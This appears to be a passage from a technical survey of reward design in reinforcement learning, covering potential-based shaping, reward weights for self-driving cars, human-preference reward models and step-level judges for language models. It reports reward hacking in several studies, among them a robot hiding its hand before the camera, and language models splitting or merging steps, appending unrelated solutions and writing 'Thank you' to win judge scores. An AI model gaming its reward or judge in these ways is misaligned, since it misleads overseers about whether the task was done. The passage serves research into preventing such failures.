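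A larger environment requires more of this knowledge. Straight-line distance is a fair potential in an empty room, but in a furnished house it draws the robot into the corner nearest the door, on the wrong side of the sofa. Measuring along walkable paths requires a map that includes locked doors and moving obstacles. Omissions here are less serious than omissions from the list of things that matter, because a poor potential slows training without changing the ranking of policies. But there is no limit to how much it can slow training, and preserving the optimal policy is of little use if the agent never finishes learning.

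One response is to get the potential from a model that has already learned something about the world. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that handles both images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the best behaviour. The shaping rewards still cancel if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, even if the potential has changed since.

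Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong base reward, because it is guaranteed to preserve that reward's ranking of behaviours, including any mistakes in it. In the earlier example of a checkpoint that gives its reward repeatedly, the total at γ = 0.99 was 24.4 for looping and 9.0 for finishing. If the potential is minus the distance to the finish line, which starts 10 steps away, shaping adds 10 to both totals, making them 34.4 and 19.0. The shaping may lead a beginner to the finish line sooner, but the agent will still learn to loop as training continues. The same is true of the boat in CoastRunners.

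### Potentials for language-model agents

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies the theorem to agents built on language models. Yi and Song train a controller for an agent's harness, the program around the model that decides whether to next retrieve information, call a tool, check a draft, revise it or submit. They prove that adding differences of a potential to the reward shifts every controller's expected return by the same constant, if the final potential is 0.

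They contrast this with a bonus for an action. In their counterexample, the controller chooses once between submitting, which leads to a good result worth 1, and checking, which leads to a bad result worth 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking makes checking the best policy. Such a large bonus is an extreme case, but small bonuses add up. At 0.1 per check, an agent with time for 20 checks could collect a total bonus of 2. A designer who wants to encourage checking can instead attach a potential to the state in which the draft has passed a check. The agent then receives a reward for the first check but nothing for repeating it, because the state has not changed, and the last step subtracts the reward given for the first check.

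The experiments do not test shaping, because Yi and Song set the potential to 0 everywhere and trained on final scores alone. One comparison is still relevant to bonuses for actions. Forcing a check before every submission changed average accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points across eight settings. The learned controller raised accuracy by 18.2, 13.2 and 10.0 points in the three best settings, although it checked in fewer than a fifth of episodes. A bonus for checking would therefore have rewarded a habit that did little good by itself. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each setting had at most 20 test tasks.

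Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to split an instruction into subgoals and to score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. They use this score as the potential in reward shaping, and argue that the best policy therefore stays the same however wrong the scores are. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explicitly makes no such guarantee for the reward code its language models write.

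They check the claim on a task with three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and four different potentials, and the best policy is the same each time. However, they do not set the final state's potential to 0. The best policy is worth 0.9 before shaping. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 × 1 and so includes the final state's potential. This did not change the best policy here, but a final potential of −3, with 1 elsewhere, would have made it better never to finish. Finishing would be worth 0.9 − 1 − 0.81 × 3 = −2.53, while standing still for ever would be worth −1. Potentials between 0 and 1 rule out that case, but a high potential for a dead end that stops the episode could still mislead the agent, as in Grześ's example.

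Rewards for progress also fail to cancel when the subgoal changes, because the formula scores the states before and after a step against the same subgoal. Suppose the agent picks up a key and its score for "fetch the key" reaches 1. The next step starts from its score for "open the door", which might be 0.1. The agent was credited with 1 and loses only 0.1, so it keeps 0.9. If a revised plan sends it to fetch the key again, it can gain a similar amount again. The rewards would cancel if the formula scored the new state against the new subgoal.

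There is also no evidence yet that these scores speed up learning. In the only training experiment, Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off because calling the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Over three short runs each, the agent with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28.1%, with wide, overlapping margins of error. The program that detected completed subgoals did not recognise the language model's wording, so the agent never moved past its first subgoal.

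Exact shaping without discounting adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every attempt at a task, and the grouping method that Pu and colleagues analysed removes it again by subtracting the group's average. Shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in potential to assign this credit, with potentials estimated from groups of attempts. *TACO* (2026) does something similar for agents that use tools, and describes the theorem as a soundness argument for its method, not a guarantee for the whole procedure. TACO's potentials are only estimates of a state's value, and it rescales rewards within each group, which the theorem does not cover.

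Hu and colleagues gave up the guarantee of an unchanged ranking so that their algorithm could distinguish between failed attempts. In their computing tasks, a failed attempt keeps a quarter of its final progress score, whereas strict shaping would have cancelled the whole score.

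## Setting and revising the reward terms

Potential-based shaping leaves the base reward unchanged, so the designer still has to get that reward right. For a robot crossing an empty room, a single reward for reaching the door may be enough. A self-driving car has to reach its destination, lose little time, avoid hitting anyone, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable. The learning algorithm accepts only one number per step, so designers usually write a term for each aim, weight the terms and add them up. The weights determine how much of one aim the car will give up for another.

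### What a weight commits the designer to

Suppose a designer gives the car +1 for every 100 metres it drives and −100 for every collision. The car earns 100 points over 10 km, the same number it loses in a collision. A car that crashes once every 10 km therefore has a return of 0, the same as a car that stays parked. A car that crashes once every 11 km gains a net 10 points over each 11 km, so its return is higher than the parked car's.

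Driving and staying parked earn the same when the distance between collisions is

break-even distance = penalty per collision ÷ reward per kilometre,

which here is 100 ÷ 10 = 10 km. If the designer thinks that a car should stay off the road unless it can drive a million kilometres between collisions, the penalty has to be 10 million. Doubling both weights changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. A penalty of 100 is therefore neither harsh nor lenient by itself. Together with the other weight, it amounts to a claim that 10 km of driving makes up for a collision.

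The trained car will not necessarily crash that often. If it can avoid collisions without losing progress, it earns more by avoiding them. The ratio matters when avoiding collisions means making less progress. Suppose the car has ten hours, can continue after a crash, and can either drive at 100 km/h and crash every 50 km or drive at 50 km/h and never crash. At the higher speed it covers 1,000 km and earns 10,000 − 20 × 100 = 8,000. At the lower speed it earns 5,000. The policy with 20 collisions has the higher return as long as the penalty per collision is below 250.

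A new term can also change the trade-off between the old ones. Suppose the trip is 10 km long and takes 10 minutes, and the designer subtracts 1 point per minute until the car arrives or reaches a 60-minute limit. The parked car now gets −60, and the moving car gets 100 − 10 = 90 before any collisions. Driving therefore scores higher than parking unless the car averages at least 1.5 collisions per trip. The break-even average distance between collisions has fallen from 10 km to 6.7 km, even though the collision penalty is unchanged.

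Settings outside the reward function also affect how much each reward counts. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward about 46 seconds away counts for 1% of its value. If a car takes an icy road and crashes 46 seconds later, the 100-point penalty counts as only 1 point against taking that road. Knox also warns about learning programs that clip rewards, which means limiting them to a fixed range. If the designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

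In their work on autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, which makes the trade-offs visible. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure it uses for small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of driving were worth $1 to everybody concerned, one death every 11.6 million km would cancel the benefit. Any reward that adds up progress and collisions already implies such a number, though many people will dislike writing it down. Designers must still decide whose interests count, because passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may all want different weights, as may people in different regions.

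### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving to find out what trade-offs researchers had written down. They included every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when they began, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for a full analysis and wrote to the researchers for details that most of these papers had left out. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

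| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no argument that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 among the ten offered such an argument |
| Wrong order | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward function ranks the other way | 7 of 9 rewards |
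| Wrong risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | The other 2 of those 9 |
| Learnable loophole | A bad habit in a trained agent that raises its return | No disasters, one milder case |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term | All 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome and so count it twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that serve only to make an agent learn better | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
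| Incomplete description | A missing reward term, discount factor, ending condition or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, but in seven of the other nine, the crashing car earned more reward. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, the car earned 1 point per metre of progress, while a crash that wrecked it and took it fully out of its lane lost it about 2 points. On a 1 km route, the crashing car earned 501 points and the parked car 0. A car that arrived safely earned 1,003, so a skilled agent would still have had good reason not to crash. The flaw matters when the agent isn't skilled and should stay parked.

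A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage far too much risk. Knox gives an example in which arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

Both of the remaining rewards had this fault. One, for crossing an intersection, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that never moves gets −1 by the time limit, one that gets across gets 0.8, and one that crashes halfway gets −10.1. Compared with not moving, a success gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so about five successful crossings make up for a crash. The other reward, for driving through crowds, breaks even at about 1 km per collision, which is still 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimate for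 drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These comparisons are crude. Intersections and crowds are more dangerous than an average kilometre of road, and the human figures count only police-recorded collisions. One of the seven papers that failed the second check used a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would probably not make the seven pass, because discounting reduces the weight of a crash at the end of a drive more than the weight of the progress before it. A severalfold error in either direction would matter little when the gap is a factor of 2,000.

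Researchers may have kept collision penalties low so that a beginner would keep driving and learn. Suppose an agent earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 10 million per crash, which gives a break-even distance of a million kilometres. A beginner that crashes every kilometre would learn to stay parked and get no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with an agent that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The designer still has to state the true value, and training ends with it in force. A penalty that suits a beginner and never changes would be too small for an agent that has learned to drive.

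### Hints that become part of the goal

The shaping terms in the 13 papers included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or not steering straight, and a bonus for overtaking. The behaviour these terms encourage often goes with good driving, but each term can conflict with it. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

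A fuel term can also conflict with safety, since saving fuel discourages hard acceleration, even to escape a collision. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a reward for staying in the centre of the lane, because people do want to save fuel. With the right weights, a car gives up fuel for safety, or a little time to save fuel, only when the exchange is worth it. Nobody wants a car to be in the centre of its lane for its own sake, so when the car gives up something else to stay there, its return can rise while the result gets worse.

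None of the eight fully analysed papers that used shaping stated which reward terms were the goal and which were hints. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those discussed the harm it did. Its racing car did not take the best line because the reward made it keep to the middle of the track. Most of the eight also judged their trained cars by measures other than the return. A reader who sees frequent collisions in such a paper cannot easily tell whether the agent learned badly or learned exactly what the reward specified.

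Even progress towards the destination is hard to write as part of the goal. The obvious formula rewards the car for the share of the route it covers, up to a total of 1 for a complete trip. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both services average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. With potential-based shaping, the car would lose its progress reward if it didn't finish the trip, but it keeps that reward when progress is part of the goal. A bonus for arriving would give the second service a higher average, but the designer would still have to decide what a drop-off short of the destination is worth. For a passenger going to a drug store, that may depend on whether they need urgent medicine or a snack.

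This also shows a limit of adding reward terms together, since enough of one always makes up for a lack of another. If a trip succeeds only when the car arrives and hits nobody, the sum of a progress term and a collision term does not express that condition.

### Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves

All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues chose their terms, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

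Revising a reward after watching an agent train is natural, since the agent's behaviour often reveals an omission. But the designer sees only how the reward works with one learning algorithm and its settings. If that algorithm makes large corrections after each reward, large rewards may stop it from settling on a policy, so the designer shrinks them. This fits the reward to that algorithm, and the smaller rewards may work poorly with one that makes small corrections.

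Booth and colleagues tested how far this goes in a small grid world with food in one corner, water in another, and walls blocking some of the routes. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

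They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the actual task. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward that beat another under the first discount factor had only about a 54% chance of beating it under the second. With one reward, the agent avoided hunger for about 6 steps per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 runs.

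Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With a smaller set of 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best reward in the set gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which is the task itself with no hints.

Some of this has causes other than fitting the reward to an algorithm. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, as in the checkpoint example. And when thousands of rewards perform about equally well, chance differences between ten agents will change how the rewards rank. But neither effect explains the large reversals that persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. A comparison between algorithms is therefore suspect if somebody tuned the reward using one of them.

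### Thirty designers and a simple grid

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people who had researched or used reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The paper calls them "experts", a generous term given that most were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

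The participants tried about four reward functions each. Nearly all of them (97%) added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task reward. The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% did. The participants who wrote the other 53% had either not tested enough layouts of the tiny grid to notice the failure or not recognised it.

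One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be hungry than thirsty. They set the rewards to 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

A rough calculation for food and water nine steps apart shows why. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry and is thirsty about one step in eleven, so it averages about 0.18 per step. An agent that goes to eat earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food. The participant had scored how good each state was without considering how long the agent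 would spend in it.

Booth and colleagues found this approach in 83% of participants, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider the approach the main cause of the faulty rewards. A designer makes the same mistake by judging a collision penalty by its size instead of by how many kilometres of driving earn enough reward to offset it.

They also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) fitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. This figure is weaker because they counted a participant if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by as little as 4 of the 200 steps in an episode, under any of three standard algorithms. The test also ignores the participant's own algorithm, so it includes people who just made a bad final choice. Some differences were large, though. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per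 episode under one of the three algorithms, and submitted one that gave about 0.2.

Both groups of researchers recommend writing two reward functions, one that states the task and one that includes hints, much like Sorg's designer reward and agent reward. The designer changes the task reward only when their understanding of the task changes, but can tune the reward with hints freely. Knox adds that designers should plot the returns from both during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is collecting rewards for hints at the expense of the task. This check exposes a bad hint early, but it depends on the task reward having sound weights, and trial and error on agents does not produce them.

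### Learning the reward from comparisons

People often recognise good behaviour that they could not describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues relied on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to avoid writing reward terms at all. Their agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment a reward that explains these choices. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

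If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the model assumes that

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal sums mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match people's choices as well as possible. The researchers trained several networks and asked people mainly about pairs on which the networks disagreed. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

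Agents trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The method also worked where no reward existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also worked for two hours on a reward function for the backflip, but the robot trained with it moved less elegantly.

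Learning the reward from human judgements removes the need to turn an idea of a good backflip into terms and weights, but the reward then depends on what people can see. The grasping robot that Skalse and colleagues recall earned reward by placing its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the images. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. The fix depended on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder to count on when the behaviour is more complicated than a grasp.

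Human judges can also reintroduce rewards for progress. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random rarely passes another car. The judges tended to favour any progress towards passing, which helped the agent trained on their choices outperform a standard algorithm trained on the game's score. But nobody had recorded this preference for progress separately, so the reward model mixed the goal with the judges' ideas about how to reach it, as the rewards in the driving papers did. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of that game are hard to judge.

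Comparing short clips is also a poor way to set the penalty for a rare disaster. Suppose people compare clips of a car crashing with clips of a car driving slowly, and always prefer the slow car. A 10-point lead for the slow clip predicts this choice with a probability of 99.995%, and a 1,000-point lead predicts it almost perfectly. The comparisons therefore show that a crash is much worse, but barely distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 1,000. As the break-even calculation shows, that could be the difference between one crash every kilometre and one every 100 km. To choose between these penalties, people would have to compare risks that a two-second clip can't show, such as a faster service with one crash per 100,000 km against a slower one with half as many.

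Comparing clips of equal length also doesn't determine the average level of the reward. If the reward for every moment rises by 1, both clips' sums rise equally and the predicted choices stay the same. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. Knox points out that adding a constant can change the best policy when some episodes are longer than others. If the constant makes most steps negative, an agent may gain by ending the episode early, like the robot that earned the most reward by falling down the stairs.

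A designer can at least check a learned reward in the same ways as a written one, for example by testing whether it scores a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues recommend this because a task like driving has no true reward to compare the learned one with. A learned reward that passes can still be wrong in other cases, and an agent that trains against it for long enough may find those errors.

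### Reward code from a language model

A language model can instead write the reward as program code. Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, Eureka, in 2023. In the usual procedure, as *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the system generates several candidate rewards, tests or refines them, and trains the agent on the one it selects. The designer can try many more formulas without having to write them. But this is still trial and error, so it can still fit the reward to the algorithm used in the tests. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually settle on a reward before tuning the other settings. Their results suggest searching for the reward and the other settings together.

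The best candidate reward may also depend on how skilled the agent already is. To test this, Wu and colleagues copied the agent at several points in training, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on a common measure of success. Copies made at the same point start with the same skills, so the differences between them come mostly from the rewards. In a simulated robot-arm task where success is rare at first, either no reward won consistently early in training or one with many hints did. Later, a reward closer to the actual task won consistently. A designer who tested the rewards only early in training might have discarded the one that worked better later.

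They then trained agents with three hand-written candidates, using eight runs for each plan:

| Training plan | Peak success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Reward with hints for a short warm-up, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same, with a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

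Extra training accounts for most of the advantage in peak score but none of it in final score. The length of the warm-up mattered. Programs that set the time of the switch during training had peak scores between 0.05 and 0.11, lower than with no switch.

The results with rewards from a language model are less settled. The short warm-up raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of candidates that the researchers had hardly filtered, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another set that they had lightly edited. For the second set, they also chose a plan on some runs and tested it on others, but they report the test score as 0.298 in one place and 0.125 in another. Every method failed on a block-stacking task, so there was nothing to compare. Wu and colleagues therefore present their procedure as a diagnostic check for small sets of candidates, not as a schedule that works everywhere.

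The procedure also needs a measure of success that is independent of the candidates. The designer can count successes for a robot arm, but a measure for a car would have to weigh completed trips against collisions, and somebody would still have to decide how many kilometres of driving make up for a crash.

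## Rewarding each step of a language model's work

A simulator records how far a car has driven and whether it has crashed. There are no such measurements of a language model's progress through a proof or a piece of software, so designers often train another model to judge that progress. One such model, called a process reward model, scores each step of the work. In mathematics, a step is usually a line or short paragraph of a solution. For an agent that uses tools, it is usually one turn, in which the model reasons, issues a command and receives the output.

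Step scores are most attractive when a task takes dozens of turns. With an outcome reward alone, the grouping method that Pu and colleagues analysed gives every turn in an attempt the same score. If an attempt succeeds after 60 turns, the algorithm makes all 60 more likely, including any the agent wasted repeating a command that had already failed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) had a language model label each turn by an agent that edits film trailers as good, neutral or bad. In three fairly short kinds of task, good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. In the longest kind, which took the untrained agent 87 turns on average, 17% of turns were good and 36% were bad, so a single score for the whole attempt is a poor guide to which turns to encourage.

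### Training a model to judge steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used collection of step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to some 12,000 mathematics problems. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues used these labels to train a judge. They took a 7-billion-parameter language model that was already good at mathematics and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. They trained first the new layer alone, then the whole model, to tell right steps from wrong ones.

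Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer, but this takes a lot of computing and requires knowing the answer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, labelled steps without using the answers. They had a model with 32 billion parameters check each solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as its label. They also labelled 788 steps themselves, and the majority verdicts agreed with theirs on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A judge trained on such labels writes its verdicts as text, and one version explains each verdict before giving it.

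A trained judge can help choose among existing answers, even if its scores aren't used to train another model. Cheng and colleagues took 1,024 answers that another model had written to each problem in a mathematics benchmark. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer whose steps the judge scored best 62.6%. The judge made mistakes here too, but the model that wrote the answers was not being trained to get higher scores.

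Using the scores as a reward adds that pressure. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model that learned from rewards for verifiable answers, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Rahman and colleagues found that majority votes gave good step labels but failed as a direct reward. When they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, accuracy at first kept pace with training on true answers. It collapsed after 150 training steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

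### How the total creates the exploit

The judge gives one score per step, and the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the judge gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and a solution has three right steps and one wrong one. The model can split the three right steps into twelve smaller ones without changing the mathematics. It can also write the whole solution as one long step, where the judge may overlook the error.

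| How the scores combine | 3 right steps, 1 wrong | 12 right steps, 1 wrong | One long step that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Worst step | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The solution contains the same error in every column. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, splitting steps raises it. If it is the average, both splitting and merging can raise it, so which one the model learns may depend on which it happens to try and on how easily the judge misses an error. Under the worst-step rule, splitting doesn't help, but merging still raises the reward if the judge accepts the merged step.

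Rahman and colleagues observed both habits when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (right steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the solution as a whole and 0 otherwise. The model learned to split its steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by which time it was spreading simple additions over several steps. Of the four rewards the researchers compared, this one produced the lowest test accuracy.

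The grouping method cancels the modest weight of 0.4 when the judge rejects every solution in a group, just as it cancels the weights on other progress rewards when every attempt fails. Splitting can then determine which failed solution the algorithm encourages most.

Another of their rewards had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of step markers. This reward gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then compared the result with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step. Each of the ten steps earns 0.1 and the single step earns 1, so both solutions earn 1 in total. But the average over the 11 steps is about 0.18. The single step is far above that average and each of the ten is below it, so this part of the reward encourages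 the one-step solution and discourages the ten-step one.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a different formula. They subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other solutions, once for every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. Their model eventually wrote a single, extremely long step, so the judge could not check the work step by step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes, and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

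In both studies, the way the designers counted steps rewarded the model for changing how it divided its work. A reward based on changes in the estimated chance of success, as in potential-based shaping, would avoid this particular problem, because splitting a step would split its reward into parts that add up to the same total.

Careful arithmetic does not help if the judge assesses the wrong work. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on the judge's overall verdict alone. When there was no rule about the form of an answer, the models learned to attempt the given problem and then append the solution to an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The judge assessed the appended solution and gave full marks. With either version of the step judge, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The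 researchers stopped this by rewarding a response only if it contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

### Thinking without solving

By default, most reinforcement learning programs evaluate a step by adding up the scores from that point on. Cheng and colleagues show how this can affect a language model, using one wrong solution from their training runs. The solution had three steps of preliminary thinking, followed by six steps of working that contained several errors.

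Each step's total was its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. The thinking steps had totals of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the working steps had totals between −0.17 and −1.24. The algorithm therefore made the thinking more likely and the working less likely, although the thinking had not produced a correct solution. A judge can find little to mark as wrong in a plan to solve a problem, but any calculation may contain a mistake. If the same thing happens in many solutions, the model learns to think about problems without ever solving them.

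Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for the correct answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the worst score. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, and the steps after it receive 0. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to the error, while the later ones no longer affect the result. A short formula produces nearly the same effect without changing the rest of the program:

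new score of step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is the judge's score for step i, the sum runs over all the steps, and T is a small positive number. The lowest score gets the largest weight, and almost all of it if T is small enough. The program then adds up the new scores as before. In the nine-step example, with T = 1, every step had a negative total. The totals ranged from −0.05 to −0.32, and the lowest belonged to the first wrong step.

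With this change, training remained stable for over 200 steps. The best version of the model averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks, against 48.3 for a model trained only on correct answers. On one benchmark, training with the judge reached the same accuracy as training without it in about 30% as many steps. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show that the model trained on the judge's scores alone later got worse.

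Around training step 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scores each step without knowing whether anything will follow it. It gave polite remarks high scores because they are harmless at the start of a longer answer. Under the worst-step rule, a response made up only of harmless remarks earns more than an honest attempt with one mistake. The rule had stopped the model from gaining reward by adding steps, but the model could still avoid losing reward by leaving out the difficult steps.

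Combining the worst-step scores with a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3. Nearly all of its 5-point lead over rewarding correct answers alone comes from one small benchmark, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60. On the other four, it averaged about 46 compared with 45. The combination also did better on the two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

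### Rising step scores and falling results

Mathematics solutions are short compared with the work of an agent that uses tools. Zhao and colleagues tested step rewards on such an agent, using video-editing tasks they made from 49 films and their released trailers. The agent had to choose the shots for part of a trailer, put shots in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions to a sequence that was already cut. It could inspect images, analyse sound and run editing commands, and had at most 100 turns. The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from the other six.

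The outcome reward came from programs that compared the work with the real trailer, from a language model that judged the finished work, or from both, depending on the task. A different language model scored every turn three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. A turn earned +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task. Routine operations earned 0. Errors, false claims to have checked something and persistent repetition of finished work earned −1.

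They then calculated the score that drives learning as

outcome score + λ × step score,

after comparing each part with the other attempts at the same task. For the step score, the comparison was with the same turn number in those attempts. In one training run, λ stayed at 0.5. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 of the 50 updates, faded to 0 over the next ten, and remained there.

| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Trimming shots | Sound and transitions | Overall | Runs that hit a limit |
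|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With a fixed step reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| With a step reward that fades out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed step reward, the agent's step scores kept rising during training while its outcome scores fell after update 30. By the end, 44.1% of test runs hit a limit, usually with the agent still gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. On the task of choosing shots, it scored 0.482, which was worse than the untrained model and almost exactly what an agent would get by submitting every available shot without looking at any (0.478).

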